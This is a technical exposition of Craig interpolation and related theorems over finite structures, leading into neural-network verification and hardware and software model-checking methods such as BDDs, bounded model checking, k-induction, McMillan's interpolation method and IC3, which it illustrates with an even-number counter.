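### Why no first-order sentence expresses "even"

The proof uses the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, in which two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play m rounds on two structures. In each round, Spoiler picks an element of either structure, and Duplicator answers with an element of the other. Duplicator wins if the chosen elements match at the end. When equality is the only symbol, they match if two picks in one structure are the same element exactly when the corresponding picks in the other are.

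Suppose both domains have at least m elements. If Spoiler picks an element that is already in play, Duplicator answers with its partner. If Spoiler picks a new element, Duplicator does too. Before each round at most m − 1 elements of each domain are in play, so a new one is always available, and Duplicator wins.

*Quantifier depth*, the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, connects the game to logic. "There are at least three elements" has depth 3, because it means "there is an x, and there is a y, and there is a z, all different". If some sentence of depth m is true in one structure and false in the other, Spoiler can win in m rounds. If the sentence begins with "there is an x", Spoiler picks a suitable x in the structure where the sentence is true. The rest of the sentence is then false of any element Duplicator picks in the other structure. If the sentence begins with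 "for every x", Spoiler picks a counterexample in the structure where the sentence is false. Each round removes one quantifier. After m rounds, the remaining statement is about which picks are equal, and it is true in one structure and false in the other, so the picks don't match.

Duplicator wins the m-round game on a domain of m elements and a domain of m + 1 elements. The two domains therefore satisfy the same sentences of depth m, although one has an even number of elements and the other an odd number. This holds for every m, and every sentence has finite depth, so no first-order sentence that uses only equality expresses evenness.

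The two usual proofs of Craig's theorem fail over finite structures. One extracts the interpolant from a formal proof that A implies B, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no proof system can prove everything that is true in all finite structures. The other uses *compactness*, the principle that a list of sentences has a model if every finite part of the list does. This principle is false for finite models. For example, every finite part of the list "there is at least one element", "there are at least two elements", and so on has a finite model, but the whole list has only infinite models.

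### Definitions that nobody can write down

Evert Beth's theorem that every implicit definition has an explicit one also fails over finite structures. A theory *implicitly defines* a symbol if the domain and certain other symbols leave only one possible meaning for it. The theory *explicitly defines* the symbol if it implies that the symbol is equivalent to a formula in those other symbols. According to *Interpolation in model theory* (2025), Beth proved his theorem well before Craig published his, but it is now usually presented as a consequence of Craig's.

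Ten Cate and Comer illustrate the distinction with height. We can explicitly define "tallest" in terms of "taller than", since the tallest person is the one nobody is taller than. We can't define "taller than" in terms of "tallest", because if we know only which of three people is the tallest, the other two could still be in either order.

Beth's theorem follows from Craig's. Suppose a theory T implicitly defines P, and let T′ be T with P replaced by a new symbol P′. Since the other symbols determine P, "T holds and P is true of x" implies "if T′ holds, P′ is true of x". P occurs only on the left and P′ only on the right, so an interpolant contains neither and explicitly defines P.

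A device with a light that is on at the first moment and switches at every step gives a counterexample over finite structures. Its runs are described using only "earlier than" and "the light is on". In a finite run, the order of the moments determines when the light is on: at the first, third, fifth and every later odd-numbered moment. An explicit definition would be a first-order formula that picks out those moments using only the order. The sentence "the last moment satisfies this formula" would then be true exactly in runs of odd length.

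Another game rules this out. Spoiler can now use the order, but Duplicator still wins m rounds on lines of 2^m − 1 and 2^m moments. With r rounds left, Spoiler can only tell apart distances shorter than about 2^r, so Duplicator copies short distances exactly and keeps long ones long. A sentence of depth 10 therefore can't distinguish a run of 1,023 moments from one of 1,024. Beth's theorem still holds over all structures because an infinite line can contain unreachable moments, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The light could be in either phase at those moments, so the theory doesn't define it even implicitly.

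### Sentences that use an order without depending on it

A program that searches a set of records usually reads them in the order they are stored in memory, even if any other order would give the same answer. The logical counterpart is an *order-invariant* sentence, which contains a symbol for an order of the domain but has the same truth value whichever order is used. Over all structures, every order-invariant sentence is equivalent to one without the order symbol. The proof introduces a symbol Z for the truth value of the sentence. By invariance, the symbols other than the order determine Z, so Beth's theorem gives an explicit definition of Z in those symbols.

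Over finite structures, some order-invariant first-order sentences have no first-order equivalent that omits the order. The example in ten Cate and Comer uses perfect binary trees, in which every node except a leaf has two children and all leaves are equally far from the root. The vocabulary has relations for child and descendant, but none that distinguishes a node's two children. An order does distinguish them, since one child comes first. Consider the path that starts at the root, goes to the second child, then to that node's first child, and keeps alternating down to a leaf. The tree's depth is even if the last step leads to a first child, and a first-order sentence with the order can express that it does. A different order can lead to a different leaf, but whether the sentence is true depends only on the depth. A game argument shows that no first-order sentence without the order can distinguish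 even from odd depth in these trees. Making the sentence invariant on all finite structures, not only on perfect trees, takes further work.

### A derivation for domains of at most N elements

Gurevich's counterexample concerns the all-sizes question. For the size-bounded question, an interpolant exists but has to be long, as the following derivation from the same game shows.

If structures have at most N elements, a sentence can list every even size up to N, such as "there are exactly 2 elements, or exactly 4, or exactly 6", and so on. First-order logic can express each size, since "exactly 4" means "at least 4 and not at least 5". The sentence is true whenever A is true and false whenever B is true, so it is an interpolant.

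Other implications have interpolants for a similar reason. A finite shared vocabulary has only finitely many different structures with at most N elements, and first-order logic can describe each of them completely. The interpolant lists the descriptions of the structures that extend to a model of A. This list may be far longer than the list of even sizes, because the number of structures grows very fast with N once the shared vocabulary contains a two-place relation.

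Comparing domains of N − 1 and N elements, where N is at least 3, gives a lower bound on depth. One size is even and the other odd, so the interpolant must be true in one domain and false in the other. Both domains have at least N − 1 elements, so Duplicator wins the game with N − 1 rounds, and no sentence of depth N − 1 or less distinguishes them. Every interpolant therefore has depth at least N. The list of even sizes attains this minimum, because within the bound it requires nothing stronger than "at least N elements".

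For N = 1,000, writing the list out directly takes about 167 million inequalities between pairs of variables. A more compact formula would still need a thousand nested quantifiers. If N is a trillion, which takes only 40 binary digits to write, an interpolant needs a trillion nested quantifiers, while A and B still fit on a few lines.

A bound on size thus guarantees that an interpolant exists, but the interpolant can be very long. The length comes from the language at the interface, because first-order logic with only equality has no short way to express that a total is even. The underlying claim is easy to prove, since pairs make an even total and one added triple makes it odd. Some fragments of first-order logic do keep interpolation over finite structures, because they cannot express sentences like A and B.

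### The same claim in bits

A verifier that checks one chip or network usually works with bits and propositional logic. In *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation*, Akbar Tabatabai (2025) describes how to translate a first-order sentence into propositional logic for a domain of fixed size n. For a binary relation R, each pair of elements i and j gets a variable r_ij, which is true if R holds between them. "For every element" becomes an "and" with n parts, and "there is an element" becomes an "or" with n parts. Since i and j are now particular elements, "i = j" has a fixed truth value.

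Under this translation, R and S have separate variables, so the two formulas in the parity example share none and the interpolant is a constant, "true" if n is even and "false" if n is odd. But a small interpolant doesn't guarantee a short proof. For odd n, one must still prove that n elements cannot be paired off, and the shortest resolution proofs of this grow exponentially, as they do for the pigeonhole principle.

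In propositional logic, whenever A implies B, the implication has an interpolant. We can remove a variable q that occurs only in A by joining two copies of A with "or", replacing q with "true" in one and "false" in the other. For example, "(x or q) and (not q or y)" becomes "y or x". Repeating this for every variable that B doesn't contain leaves an interpolant that uses only the shared variables. But each removal can double the length, so removing a hundred variables could produce 2^100 copies of A.

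Every known method for constructing interpolants produces exponentially long ones in the worst case. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) reports that most researchers expect that no method avoids this, even if a repeated subformula counts only once towards the length, which amounts to treating the formula as a circuit.

### Mundici's argument

In 1984, Daniele Mundici found a reason for this expectation. The question "does the number x have a prime factor below k?" is in both NP and coNP, because the prime factorisation of x is a short certificate for either answer. Let A be "y is a prime factorisation of x with a factor below k", and let B be "z is a prime factorisation of x with no factor below k". Both are formulas of polynomial length. Because every number has only one prime factorisation, A implies "not B".

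An interpolant may contain only the shared variables, which are the bits of x and k. It is true exactly when x has a prime factor below k, so it is a circuit that decides this without a certificate. Evaluating it for different values of k makes it possible to find a factor of x. If every propositional implication had an interpolant of polynomial length, small circuits could therefore factor large numbers and break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Small circuits could also decide every problem that is in both NP and coNP.

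The argument also works for any two problems in NP that never both have the answer "yes" on the same input. For example, a graph that contains a clique of k vertices, all linked to one another, cannot be coloured with k − 1 colours so that linked vertices always differ. An interpolant separates the graphs with such a clique from those with such a colouring, though it may be true or false for graphs that have neither. Short interpolants for every implication would therefore give small separating circuits for every such pair of problems.

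Gurevich's counterexample has the same form, since a division into pairs is a certificate that the size is even. Ronald Fagin proved in 1974 that a property of finite structures is in NP exactly when one can express it as "there are relations such that" followed by a first-order sentence about those relations. If interpolation held over finite structures, every property in both NP and coNP would therefore be first-order, but evenness is in both classes and is not first-order. The corresponding question in propositional logic is whether every problem in both NP and coNP has small circuits, which is still open. Koopmann and colleagues explain that proving that some interpolants must be long would also prove that P differs from NP.

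We know more about circuits built only from "and" and "or". Suppose such a circuit separates n-vertex graphs with a clique of about n^(2/3) vertices from n-vertex graphs that need at most about n^0.6 colours. Results by Alexander Razborov, Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana, presented by Akbar Tabatabai, show that the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as 2^(c·n^0.3) for some constant c above zero.

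### Small interpolants from short proofs

Jan Krajíček proposed comparing the size of an interpolant with the length of a proof that A and B contradict each other, instead of with the lengths of A and B. A proof system has *feasible interpolation* if every proof of length s yields an interpolating circuit whose size is polynomial in s. Resolution has this property, and the conversion is simple:

1. Label every clause of A "false" and every clause of B "true".
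2. When a step removes a variable that occurs only in A, join the labels of the two clauses with "or". When it removes a variable that occurs only in B, join them with "and".
3. When a step removes a shared variable x, the new label is "if x, then the label of the clause with 'not x', otherwise the label of the clause with 'x'".

The label on the final contradiction is the interpolant. Suppose A consists of the clauses "y" and "not y or x", and B of "not x or z" and "not z":

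| Clauses combined | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "y" and "not y or x" | x | false or false = false |
| "not x or z" and "not z" | not x | true and true = true |
| "x" and "not x" | contradiction | if x, then true, otherwise false = x |

The interpolant is x, which A implies and B contradicts. Each step of the proof adds a fixed number of gates to the interpolant's circuit, so a proof with a million steps gives a circuit with at most a few million gates. A SAT solver that refutes a claim by resolution can therefore also produce a summary of the interface with little extra computation. Kenneth McMillan built a model-checking algorithm on this in 2003.

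Feasible interpolation also shows that some proofs must be long, because a short proof would give a small circuit where none exists. For the clique and colouring example, a version of the conversion produces circuits with only "and" and "or" gates. The lower bound on those circuits implies, without any unproven assumption, that resolution proofs of this claim grow exponentially. *Hard CNF Instances for Ideal Proof Systems* (2026) extends the method to proofs that work with polynomial equations.

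Stronger proof systems probably lack feasible interpolation. Akbar Tabatabai explains this with the Diffie–Hellman protocol, by which two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. The numbers N and g are public. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a modulo N, and Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b modulo N. Both can then compute the key, g^(ab) modulo N. Let A be the statement "some a and b produce these public messages and a key whose fifth bit is 1", and let B be the same statement with 0 in place of 1. The public messages determine the key, so A and B contradict each other. An interpolant computes the fifth bit of the secret key from the public values alone.

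Textbook systems for propositional logic, which allow any formula as a line of a proof, have short proofs of this contradiction. If they had feasible interpolation, small circuits could break the protocol. The same problem affects extended resolution, which can simulate these systems. The proof formats that make counting arguments short therefore do not guarantee a small summary at the interface.

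These proof systems probably also lack an efficient method for finding proofs. Suppose an algorithm could always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. If the fifth bit of the key is 0, then "the fifth bit is 1" has a short refutation, which we get by inserting Alice's and Bob's actual secrets into B in the short proof that A and B contradict each other. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the secrets could still run the algorithm on "the fifth bit is 1" for as long as the algorithm would need to find a refutation of that length. The bit is 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. So unless Diffie–Hellman is insecure, some claims have short proofs in these systems that no efficient algorithm can find.

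## Repairs to interpolation over finite structures

One can avoid Gurevich's counterexample by restricting the language of the specifications, accepting a weaker kind of interpolant, writing interpolants in a richer language, or considering only structures of a simple shape.

### Guards

The *guarded fragment* of first-order logic allows a quantifier only with a *guard*, a relation that links all the elements the statement is about. In "for every x and y, if Step(x, y), then Allowed(x, y)", the guard is Step. The three conditions for an inductive invariant all have this form, since each is about one state or one step.

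The *unary-negation fragment* allows "and", "or" and "there is" freely, but allows "not" only in front of a statement about at most one element. It can express "every bad state lies on a cycle of three steps" by saying that there is no bad state x for which there are no y and z with steps from x to y, y to z and z to x. The guarded fragment cannot express this, because no single relation links x, y and z. But the unary-negation fragment cannot express "every step is allowed", which requires negating the two-element statement Allowed(x, y).

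The *guarded-negation fragment* can express both. It also allows "not" in front of a statement about several elements if a relation links them, as in "Step(x, y) and not Allowed(x, y)". According to *Some Model Theory of Guarded Negation* (Bárány, Benedikt and ten Cate, 2020), the fragment has the *finite model property*, which means that every sentence with a model has a finite one. An algorithm can also decide whether a sentence has a model, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply and the all-sizes question is decidable for claims in the fragment. In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

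The finite model property limits what the fragment can express. The natural numbers, with each number stepping to the next, satisfy the sentences "every state has a successor", "some state has no predecessor" and "no two states have the same successor". No finite structure satisfies all three, because n states with n different successors leave no state without a predecessor. Guarded negation can express the first two, so it cannot express the third. It also cannot express that "later than" is transitive, because a transitive order in which every moment has a later one must be infinite. It cannot express both of Gurevich's sentences either, because they have an infinite model in common but no finite one.

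### From all structures to finite ones

Craig's interpolation theorem holds for the guarded negation fragment over all structures, and it also holds over finite structures because the fragment has the finite model property. Suppose A and B are sentences of the fragment and A implies B in every finite structure. Then "A and not B" has no finite model, so by the finite model property it has no model at all. A therefore implies B in all structures, so the fragment contains an interpolant, which also works in finite structures.

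The argument requires a fragment that has interpolation in the first place, and the guarded fragment does not. Suppose a system keeps a log of triples of states, and some states carry a mark. Let A and B be these statements about a state x:

- A: for some y and z, the log contains (x, y, z), and the system can step from x to y, from y to z and from z back to x.
- B: if x has a mark, then some three steps lead from x to a state with a mark.

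A and B are both guarded and share only the relation Step. A implies B because the three steps lead back to x. An interpolant must be true of every x on a cycle of three steps, because A becomes true if we put that cycle in the log. It must be false of every other x, because B becomes false if we mark x and nothing else. So it must say exactly that x lies on a cycle of three steps, which the guarded fragment cannot express. Guarded negation can express it as "there are y and z such that" followed by the three steps.

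Ten Cate and Comer (2023), in *Craig Interpolation for Decidable First-Order Fragments*, prove that guarded negation is the smallest extension of the guarded fragment with interpolation, under natural assumptions about how the extension combines formulas. They find it remarkable that a smallest extension exists, because an implication can have many interpolants and interpolation requires only one. A smallest extension can exist because some implications, like the one about the log, leave no choice of interpolant.

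The same repair has much greater drawbacks for the *two-variable fragment*, whose sentences may use only the variables x and y but can reuse them. This fragment also has the finite model property. If B is unchanged and A means that x is the only red state and that a red state can be reached from x in exactly three steps, the interpolant must again express that x lies on a cycle of three steps. The two-variable fragment cannot express this, because it cannot distinguish two separate cycles of three states from a single cycle of six. In both structures, every state has one successor, one predecessor and three states it is not linked to, and a two-variable sentence can compare only two states at a time.

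Here, interpolation requires the language to express something that needs a third variable. Ten Cate and Comer show that repeating the argument with more colours requires a fourth variable, a fifth and so on. The smallest extension of the two-variable fragment that has interpolation is therefore full first-order logic, for which the all-sizes question is undecidable.

### Weaker interpolants

The guarded fragment does have interpolants if they may use unshared symbols as guards. In the example, A itself counts as an interpolant, because it uses the log only as a guard. This weaker theorem still implies the basic form of Beth's theorem, in which an explicit definition may use every symbol except the one being defined. But the statement at the interface now mentions the first component's log, so engineers cannot replace that component with one that keeps no log unless they recheck the second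 component.

Another option is to check each implication separately for an interpolant. Jung and Wolter (2020), in *Living without Beth and Craig*, found algorithms that decide whether an implication has an interpolant within the guarded fragment, or within the two-variable fragment. Both fragments have the finite model property, so the answer is the same over finite structures as over all structures. Ten Cate and Comer note that the problem is harder than deciding whether a sentence has a model. It becomes undecidable for the two-variable fragment if the language includes two relations that must be equivalence relations.

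### Second-order interpolants

*Second-order logic* can quantify over relations, which makes interpolants easy to find. If A implies B, putting "there is a relation R such that" in front of A, for every symbol R that B does not contain, gives an interpolant. A implies this new sentence, which implies B because the truth of B doesn't depend on R. For Gurevich's example, the interpolant is "some relation divides the domain into pairs", which is true exactly when the number of elements is even.

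Evaluating such a sentence by trying every relation takes exponential time. Evenness can be checked faster, but there is probably no shortcut that works for all sentences of this form, because some of them express NP-complete properties. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of a sentence saying that a graph can be coloured with three colours.

The interpolant is also no simpler than A. If A describes a neural network, the interpolant is the statement that there are internal values that satisfy the network's equations and produce these outputs. A verifier checking whether a particular output is possible would still have to determine whether such values exist, which is the NP-complete problem of verifying the network.

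### Recursive definitions

*Least fixed-point logic* adds recursive definitions to first-order logic, such as "a state is reachable if it is a start state or a successor of a reachable state". Evaluating a given sentence takes polynomial time, because each round of the recursion must add something new and only polynomially many things can be added. But using only equality, the logic cannot express that a structure has an even number of elements, because a recursive definition must then treat all elements alike.

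If A and B also share an order on the elements, a recursive definition can pick out every second element along the order and so express evenness. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved in the 1980s that, on ordered finite structures, this logic expresses exactly the properties that a computer can check in polynomial time. But the logic probably doesn't contain an interpolant for every first-order implication over these structures. If it did, Mundici's argument would yield a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers.

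Adding recursion to the guarded fragments would let them express that a bad state is reachable. Ten Cate and Comer report that, with recursion, the unary-negation fragment keeps its interpolation theorem, while guarded negation keeps only the weaker version in which guards may stay. But these theorems concern all structures, and the extended fragments lose the finite model property, so the argument that carries interpolation over to finite structures no longer works. For example, the extended fragments can express "every state has a successor, and no state has an endless chain of predecessors", which is true of the natural numbers but of no finite structure.

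### Structures shaped like trees

Some structures are simple enough that even strong logics are manageable on them. A structure has *treewidth* at most k if one can cover it with overlapping groups of at most k + 1 elements and arrange the groups in a tree. Related elements must share a group, and the groups containing any given element must form a connected part of the tree. A line has treewidth 1, and a square grid with n rows has treewidth n.

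Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that, for a fixed k, one can check whether a fixed sentence of *monadic second-order logic* holds in a structure of treewidth at most k in time proportional to the structure's size. This logic can quantify over sets of elements but not over other relations. The algorithm works from the leaves of the tree decomposition to the root and stores only a bounded summary of the part it has finished. Bounding the treewidth also makes it decidable whether such a sentence is true in every finite structure within the bound.

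Low treewidth does not restore Craig's theorem for first-order logic. The light that switches at every step has runs that are lines, which have low treewidth, yet it is a counterexample to Beth's theorem, which would follow from Craig's. But the moments when the light is on form a set, so a second-order interpolant that quantifies over them is in monadic second-order logic. For example, the sentence "There is a set that contains the first moment, the last moment and every second moment in between" expresses that a run has odd length. Courcelle's algorithm can check this while storing little more than whether the light is on. The same method works whenever the unshared symbols stand for sets.

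However, the algorithm's running time per element can grow as a tower of exponentials with the length of the sentence. Most neural networks also have large treewidth. If every neuron in one layer of 1,000 is connected to every neuron in another layer of 1,000, the treewidth is at least 1,000.

### Faults that show in a small part

A theorem by Jerzy Łoś and Alfred Tarski gives another kind of short summary. Suppose a first-order sentence describes a fault that persists whenever someone adds elements to the system without changing the relations between the old ones. Over all structures, the sentence is then equivalent to one of the form "there are x₁, …, xₖ such that", followed by a statement without quantifiers. Every faulty system therefore contains a set of at most k elements that is enough to show the fault, and an inspector can search for such a set.

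William Tait showed in 1959 that this theorem fails over finite structures. A log with a fixed first entry and a fixed last entry gives a counterexample. Its entries have an order, and some have a link to the entry immediately after them. The log counts as faulty if the order or a link is wrong, or if every entry except the last has a link and no entry has a signature. A faulty finite log stays faulty when someone adds entries, because a new entry must either break the order or come between two linked entries, which makes that link wrong.

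No part of bounded size shows the fault, though. For any k entries in a long, fully linked log without signatures, signing a different entry leaves those k unchanged but removes the fault. An infinite log can have a gap that no link crosses, where someone can add a new signed entry without introducing an error. The fault then doesn't persist, so the log is not a counterexample to the original theorem.

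Benjamin Rossman proved in 2005 that a related theorem does hold over finite structures. It concerns faults that persist not only when the system grows but also when someone merges elements or adds relations between old ones. Such a fault always shows in a part of bounded size. The bound depends only on the sentence describing the fault, so it works much like a cutoff. The fault in the log is not of this kind, because signing an old entry removes it. Bárány and colleagues show that the Łoś–Tarski theorem also holds over finite structures for the guarded negation fragment. An algorithm can decide whether a fault described in that fragment persists when the system grows and, if so, find the sentence for the inspector to use.

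### Graph neural networks

Among AI systems, *graph neural networks* fit these logics fairly well. Their input is a graph whose nodes carry numbers, such as a social network in which each account is labelled with the number of messages it sends. In every layer, each node adds up its neighbours' numbers and passes the sum, together with its own numbers, through a small feedforward network. The same weights work for graphs of any size, so whether a claim holds for all input graphs is an all-sizes question, even though the network is fixed.

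Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, translate a quantised network and a claim about it into a logical formula. The formula can use a node's numbers, constants, addition, multiplication by constants, the activation function and an operator *agg* that sums over neighbours. For instance, "agg(1) = 4" means a node has four neighbours. The complete formula describes an input that meets the claim's conditions but produces a wrong output, so the claim is true exactly when no graph satisfies the formula.

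One of their examples is a network for detecting bots. An account that sends x messages a minute gets the score ReLU(x/125), and a second score equal to its neighbours' total divided by 1,000. The claim is that any account sending at least 100 messages a minute has a first score of at least 0.9. Their method looks for a counterexample by guessing values and working backwards:

1. It guesses a first score of 0.8, which is too low. This requires x = 100, which meets the condition.
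2. It guesses a second score of 1, so the neighbours must send 1,000 messages in total.
3. It creates four neighbours that send 250 messages each.

Nothing contradicts these choices, so this graph of five accounts is a counterexample to the claim. If the claim required a score of only 0.6, it would be true, because 100/125 is 0.8.

The search needs to cover only trees, because an L-layer network's output at a node depends only on what lies within L links of that node. A tree may have exponentially many nodes, but the search can explore one branch at a time and then discard it, so it needs only polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-hard even when every number fits in three bits. With a fixed number of layers and a small limit on each node's number of neighbours, it is in coNP.

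These formulas can express some properties that first-order logic cannot, such as whether a node has an even number of neighbours. If a network uses 8-bit numbers that wrap round from 255 to 0, agg(128) is 0 exactly when the number of neighbours is even. Sälzer and colleagues' method covers such arithmetic, so questions about graphs of all sizes can be decidable even in a language that can express evenness.

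Many graph neural networks also have a *global readout*, which adds up numbers over the whole graph in each layer. The search can then no longer discard a finished branch, because every node contributes to the same total. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is then NEXP-complete, or NP-complete if the number of nodes is limited. The paper's language can compare totals, as in "this community has more than twice as many animals as humans", which first-order logic cannot express. The comparison is reliable only while the totals stay within the range of the quantised numbers.

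Chernobrovkin and colleagues also evaluated 9,000 networks on random graphs and 80 on protein-interaction data, and found that 8-bit versions were almost as accurate as the originals. Those experiments measured accuracy, not the computing resources that verification needs. Their verification prototype, which they describe as a proof of concept, searches graphs up to a given size. The bot detector has a single layer with weights chosen for illustration. Both methods search for a counterexample to the whole claim at once and do not use interpolants to divide the work.

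Language models fit the guarded fragments less well. Guarded negation cannot express that the order of positions in a text is transitive. It also lacks the arithmetic that attention requires and the recursion needed for claims about long runs of an agent. For a single model with a fixed context window, translating the claim into propositional logic avoids these problems. Interpolation holds there without repair, though the interpolants may be too long to write down.

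## Evidence from hardware and software model checkers

The complexity theorems describe the worst case but not how often verifiers encounter it. Engineers have decades of experience running model checkers on real circuits and programs with far too many states to list. A single small example is the easiest way to see what these tools do.

### A counter that skips the odd numbers

An n-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and returns to 0 after its largest even value. The bad state is the one where every bit is 1. With three bits, the counter runs through 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the bad state is 7.

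The counter is safe because adding 2 never changes the lowest bit. That bit starts at 0, and it is 1 in the bad state. This argument works for every n, including n = 300, where the counter has about 2 × 10^90 states.

The odd numbers form a second loop, from 1 to 3 to 5 to 7 and back to 1. The counter never enters this loop, but a tool isn't given that fact, and some methods use nearly all their computation on the loop.

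### Binary decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* represents a set of states as a flowchart that tests a state's bits in a fixed order and ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". Randal Bryant showed in 1986 how to keep these diagrams small by merging identical parts and leaving out tests that make no difference. The set of all even 300-bit numbers has about 10^90 members, but its diagram tests only the lowest bit.

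A program can compute unions, intersections and successors directly on the diagrams, so it can begin with the set of initial states, add all their successors at once, and repeat until the set stops growing. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method in their 1990 paper *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*.

On the counter, the search produces the sets {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and so on. Each set has a small diagram, but the search needs 2^(n−1) − 1 rounds to collect all the even numbers, which is about 10^90 rounds for 300 bits. Diagrams can make large sets compact enough to store, but they don't reduce the number of rounds needed to follow long runs.

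One remedy is to compute which states are at most two steps apart, then four, then eight, much like Savitch's algorithm in reverse. After 299 doublings, the relation for the 300-bit counter holds between any two states with the same lowest bit, and its diagram is again tiny. On real designs, the diagrams for these relations often become too large to store.

The size of a diagram also depends heavily on the order of its tests. A diagram that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal has about a hundred tests if it reads their bits alternately. If it reads the whole first number before the second, it needs more than four billion, because it must have a separate branch for each possible value of the first number. Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for multiplying two numbers grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order.

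### Bounded model checking

In 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues proposed using a SAT solver for the search. Their method, *bounded model checking*, encodes the first k steps as one formula, with a copy of the variables for each step, and the solver looks for a run from a starting state to a bad one. Any solution is a violation that an engineer can replay. If there is none, the system is safe for k steps.

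This becomes a proof of safety once k is large enough that every reachable state can be reached within k steps. The smallest such k is a *completeness threshold*. The three-bit counter has a threshold of 3, because it reaches its last new state, 6, after three steps. With n bits the threshold is 2^(n−1) − 1, which is about two billion for 32 bits. For 300 bits, the formula would contain more copies of the counter than there are atoms in the observable universe.

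For most systems, nobody knows the threshold. A safe substitute is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, because a system can reach any reachable state without repeating one. A solver can test whether such a run of a given length exists. But this length may be far greater than the threshold. A 32-bit register that accepts any value from outside can reach every state in one step, yet it has a run of more than four billion steps without a repeat. Engineers mostly use bounded model checking to find bugs.

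### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck described a way to get proofs from shorter runs in 2000. *k-induction* consists of two checks:

1. No run from a starting state contains a bad state among its first k states.
2. Whenever k good states follow one another, the next state is good too.

With k = 1, this checks whether "the state is good" is an inductive invariant. For the three-bit counter it is not, because 5 is good and its successor, 7, is bad. The check also fails with k = 2, on 3 and 5, and with k = 3, on 1, 3 and 5. It succeeds with k = 4, because the state before 1 is 7, so no four good states in a row lead to 7. An n-bit counter has 2^(n−1) odd states, all but one of them good, so k has to be 2^(n−1), which is even larger than the completeness threshold.

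The second check can also fail for every k. This happens if a system has a loop of good but unreachable states with an exit to a bad one, since a run can go round the loop any number of times before exiting. Requiring all k states to be different fixes this and makes the method complete for finite systems.

If someone adds "the lowest bit is 0" to the property, k = 1 is enough for a counter of any size. The lift in the first section also needed an extra condition. McMillan's interpolation method and IC3 can find such conditions automatically.

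### McMillan's interpolation method

A resolution refutation cheaply yields an interpolant, and in 2003 Kenneth McMillan used this to turn failed searches for a violation into a proof. After checking that no starting state is bad, his algorithm works as follows:

1. Let R be the set of starting states, and choose a depth k.
2. Use a SAT solver to look for a run of at most k steps from a state in R to a bad state. If there is one and R is still the set of starting states, the run is a real violation. If R has grown, the run may begin in a state that the system never reaches, so return to step 1 with a larger k.
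3. If there is no such run, divide the formula into A, which describes the first step out of R, and B, which describes the later steps and the bad state. A and B share only the variables for the state after the first step. Take an interpolant I from the solver's refutation. I includes every state that is one step from R, and no state from which the system can reach a bad state within k − 1 more steps.
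4. If every state in I already belongs to R, stop. R is an inductive invariant, because it contains the starting states, no step leaves it, and it contains no bad state. Otherwise add I to R and return to step 2.

For the three-bit counter with k = 1, A allows only the state 010 after the first step, and B requires 111. They contradict each other in the lowest and highest bits. The contradiction in the lowest bit has the shorter refutation because the step copies that bit, and the resulting interpolant is "the lowest bit is 0". R now contains all the even numbers. In the next round, A allows only even numbers after the step, and the solver can refute the formula in the same way. The interpolant adds no states to R, so the algorithm stops after two rounds, as it also can with 300 bits.

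The result depends on which refutation the solver finds. A refutation that uses the highest bit gives the interpolant "the highest bit is 0", so R becomes the numbers from 0 to 3. The next interpolant might be "the top two bits are not both 1", which extends R to 5. The counter steps from 5 to 7, so the algorithm must restart with k = 2. B excludes every odd number only at k = 4, which forces the interpolants to contain only even numbers. For n bits, success is certain only at k = 2^(n−1), the same depth that k-induction needs.

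### IC3

Aaron Bradley published IC3 in 2011. The method is called *property-directed reachability*, or PDR, in many tools. Each formula it uses covers at most one step of the system. IC3 keeps a list of sets of states, called *frames*. Frame 0 is the set of starting states, and frame i contains every state reachable within i steps, and possibly others. Each later frame is described by a list of conditions that together exclude all bad states.

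1. Look for a state s in the last frame that can step to a bad state.
2. If there is one, check whether the frame before contains another state that can step to s. If so, deal with that state in the same way, one frame earlier. A chain that gets back to frame 0 is a real violation.
3. If no state in the earlier frame steps to s, the system cannot reach s in that many steps. Drop as many details from the description of s as possible while the check still succeeds and no starting state fits the description. Then exclude every state that fits what remains of it.
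4. When no state in the last frame can step to a bad state, add a new frame and carry over each condition that a step out of the last frame always preserves. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, stop, because that frame is an inductive invariant.

For the three-bit counter, frame 0 is {0} and frame 1 starts as every state except 7. In frame 1, state 5 (binary 101) can step to 7. The only state in frame 0 steps to 2, so the counter can't reach 5 in one step. The algorithm then shortens the description "the bits are 1, 0 and 1" to "the lowest bit is 1", which it can do because 0 is not odd and does not step to an odd number. This lets it exclude all odd numbers from frame 1 at once, and now no state in frame 1 can step to 7. The condition "the lowest bit is 0" carries over to frame 2, so the two frames are equal and the proof is complete.

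With 300 bits, the description of the first troublesome state lists 300 bit values, so shortening it takes about 300 small checks. The result also depends on the order in which IC3 drops bits. If it drops the lowest bit first, it can end up with "the highest bit is 1" and exclude the numbers from 4 to 7. The condition "the highest bit is 0" doesn't carry over to frame 2, because 2 steps to 4, so the algorithm must handle another state.

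| Method | What it needs | 3 bits | 32 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams, one step per round | Rounds | 3 | About 2 billion | About 10^90 |
| Bounded model checking | Depth for a proof | 3 | About 2 billion | About 10^90 |
| k-induction | k | 4 | About 2 billion | About 10^90 |
| Interpolation, with the short refutation | Rounds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| IC3, if it keeps the lowest bit | Frames after frame 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

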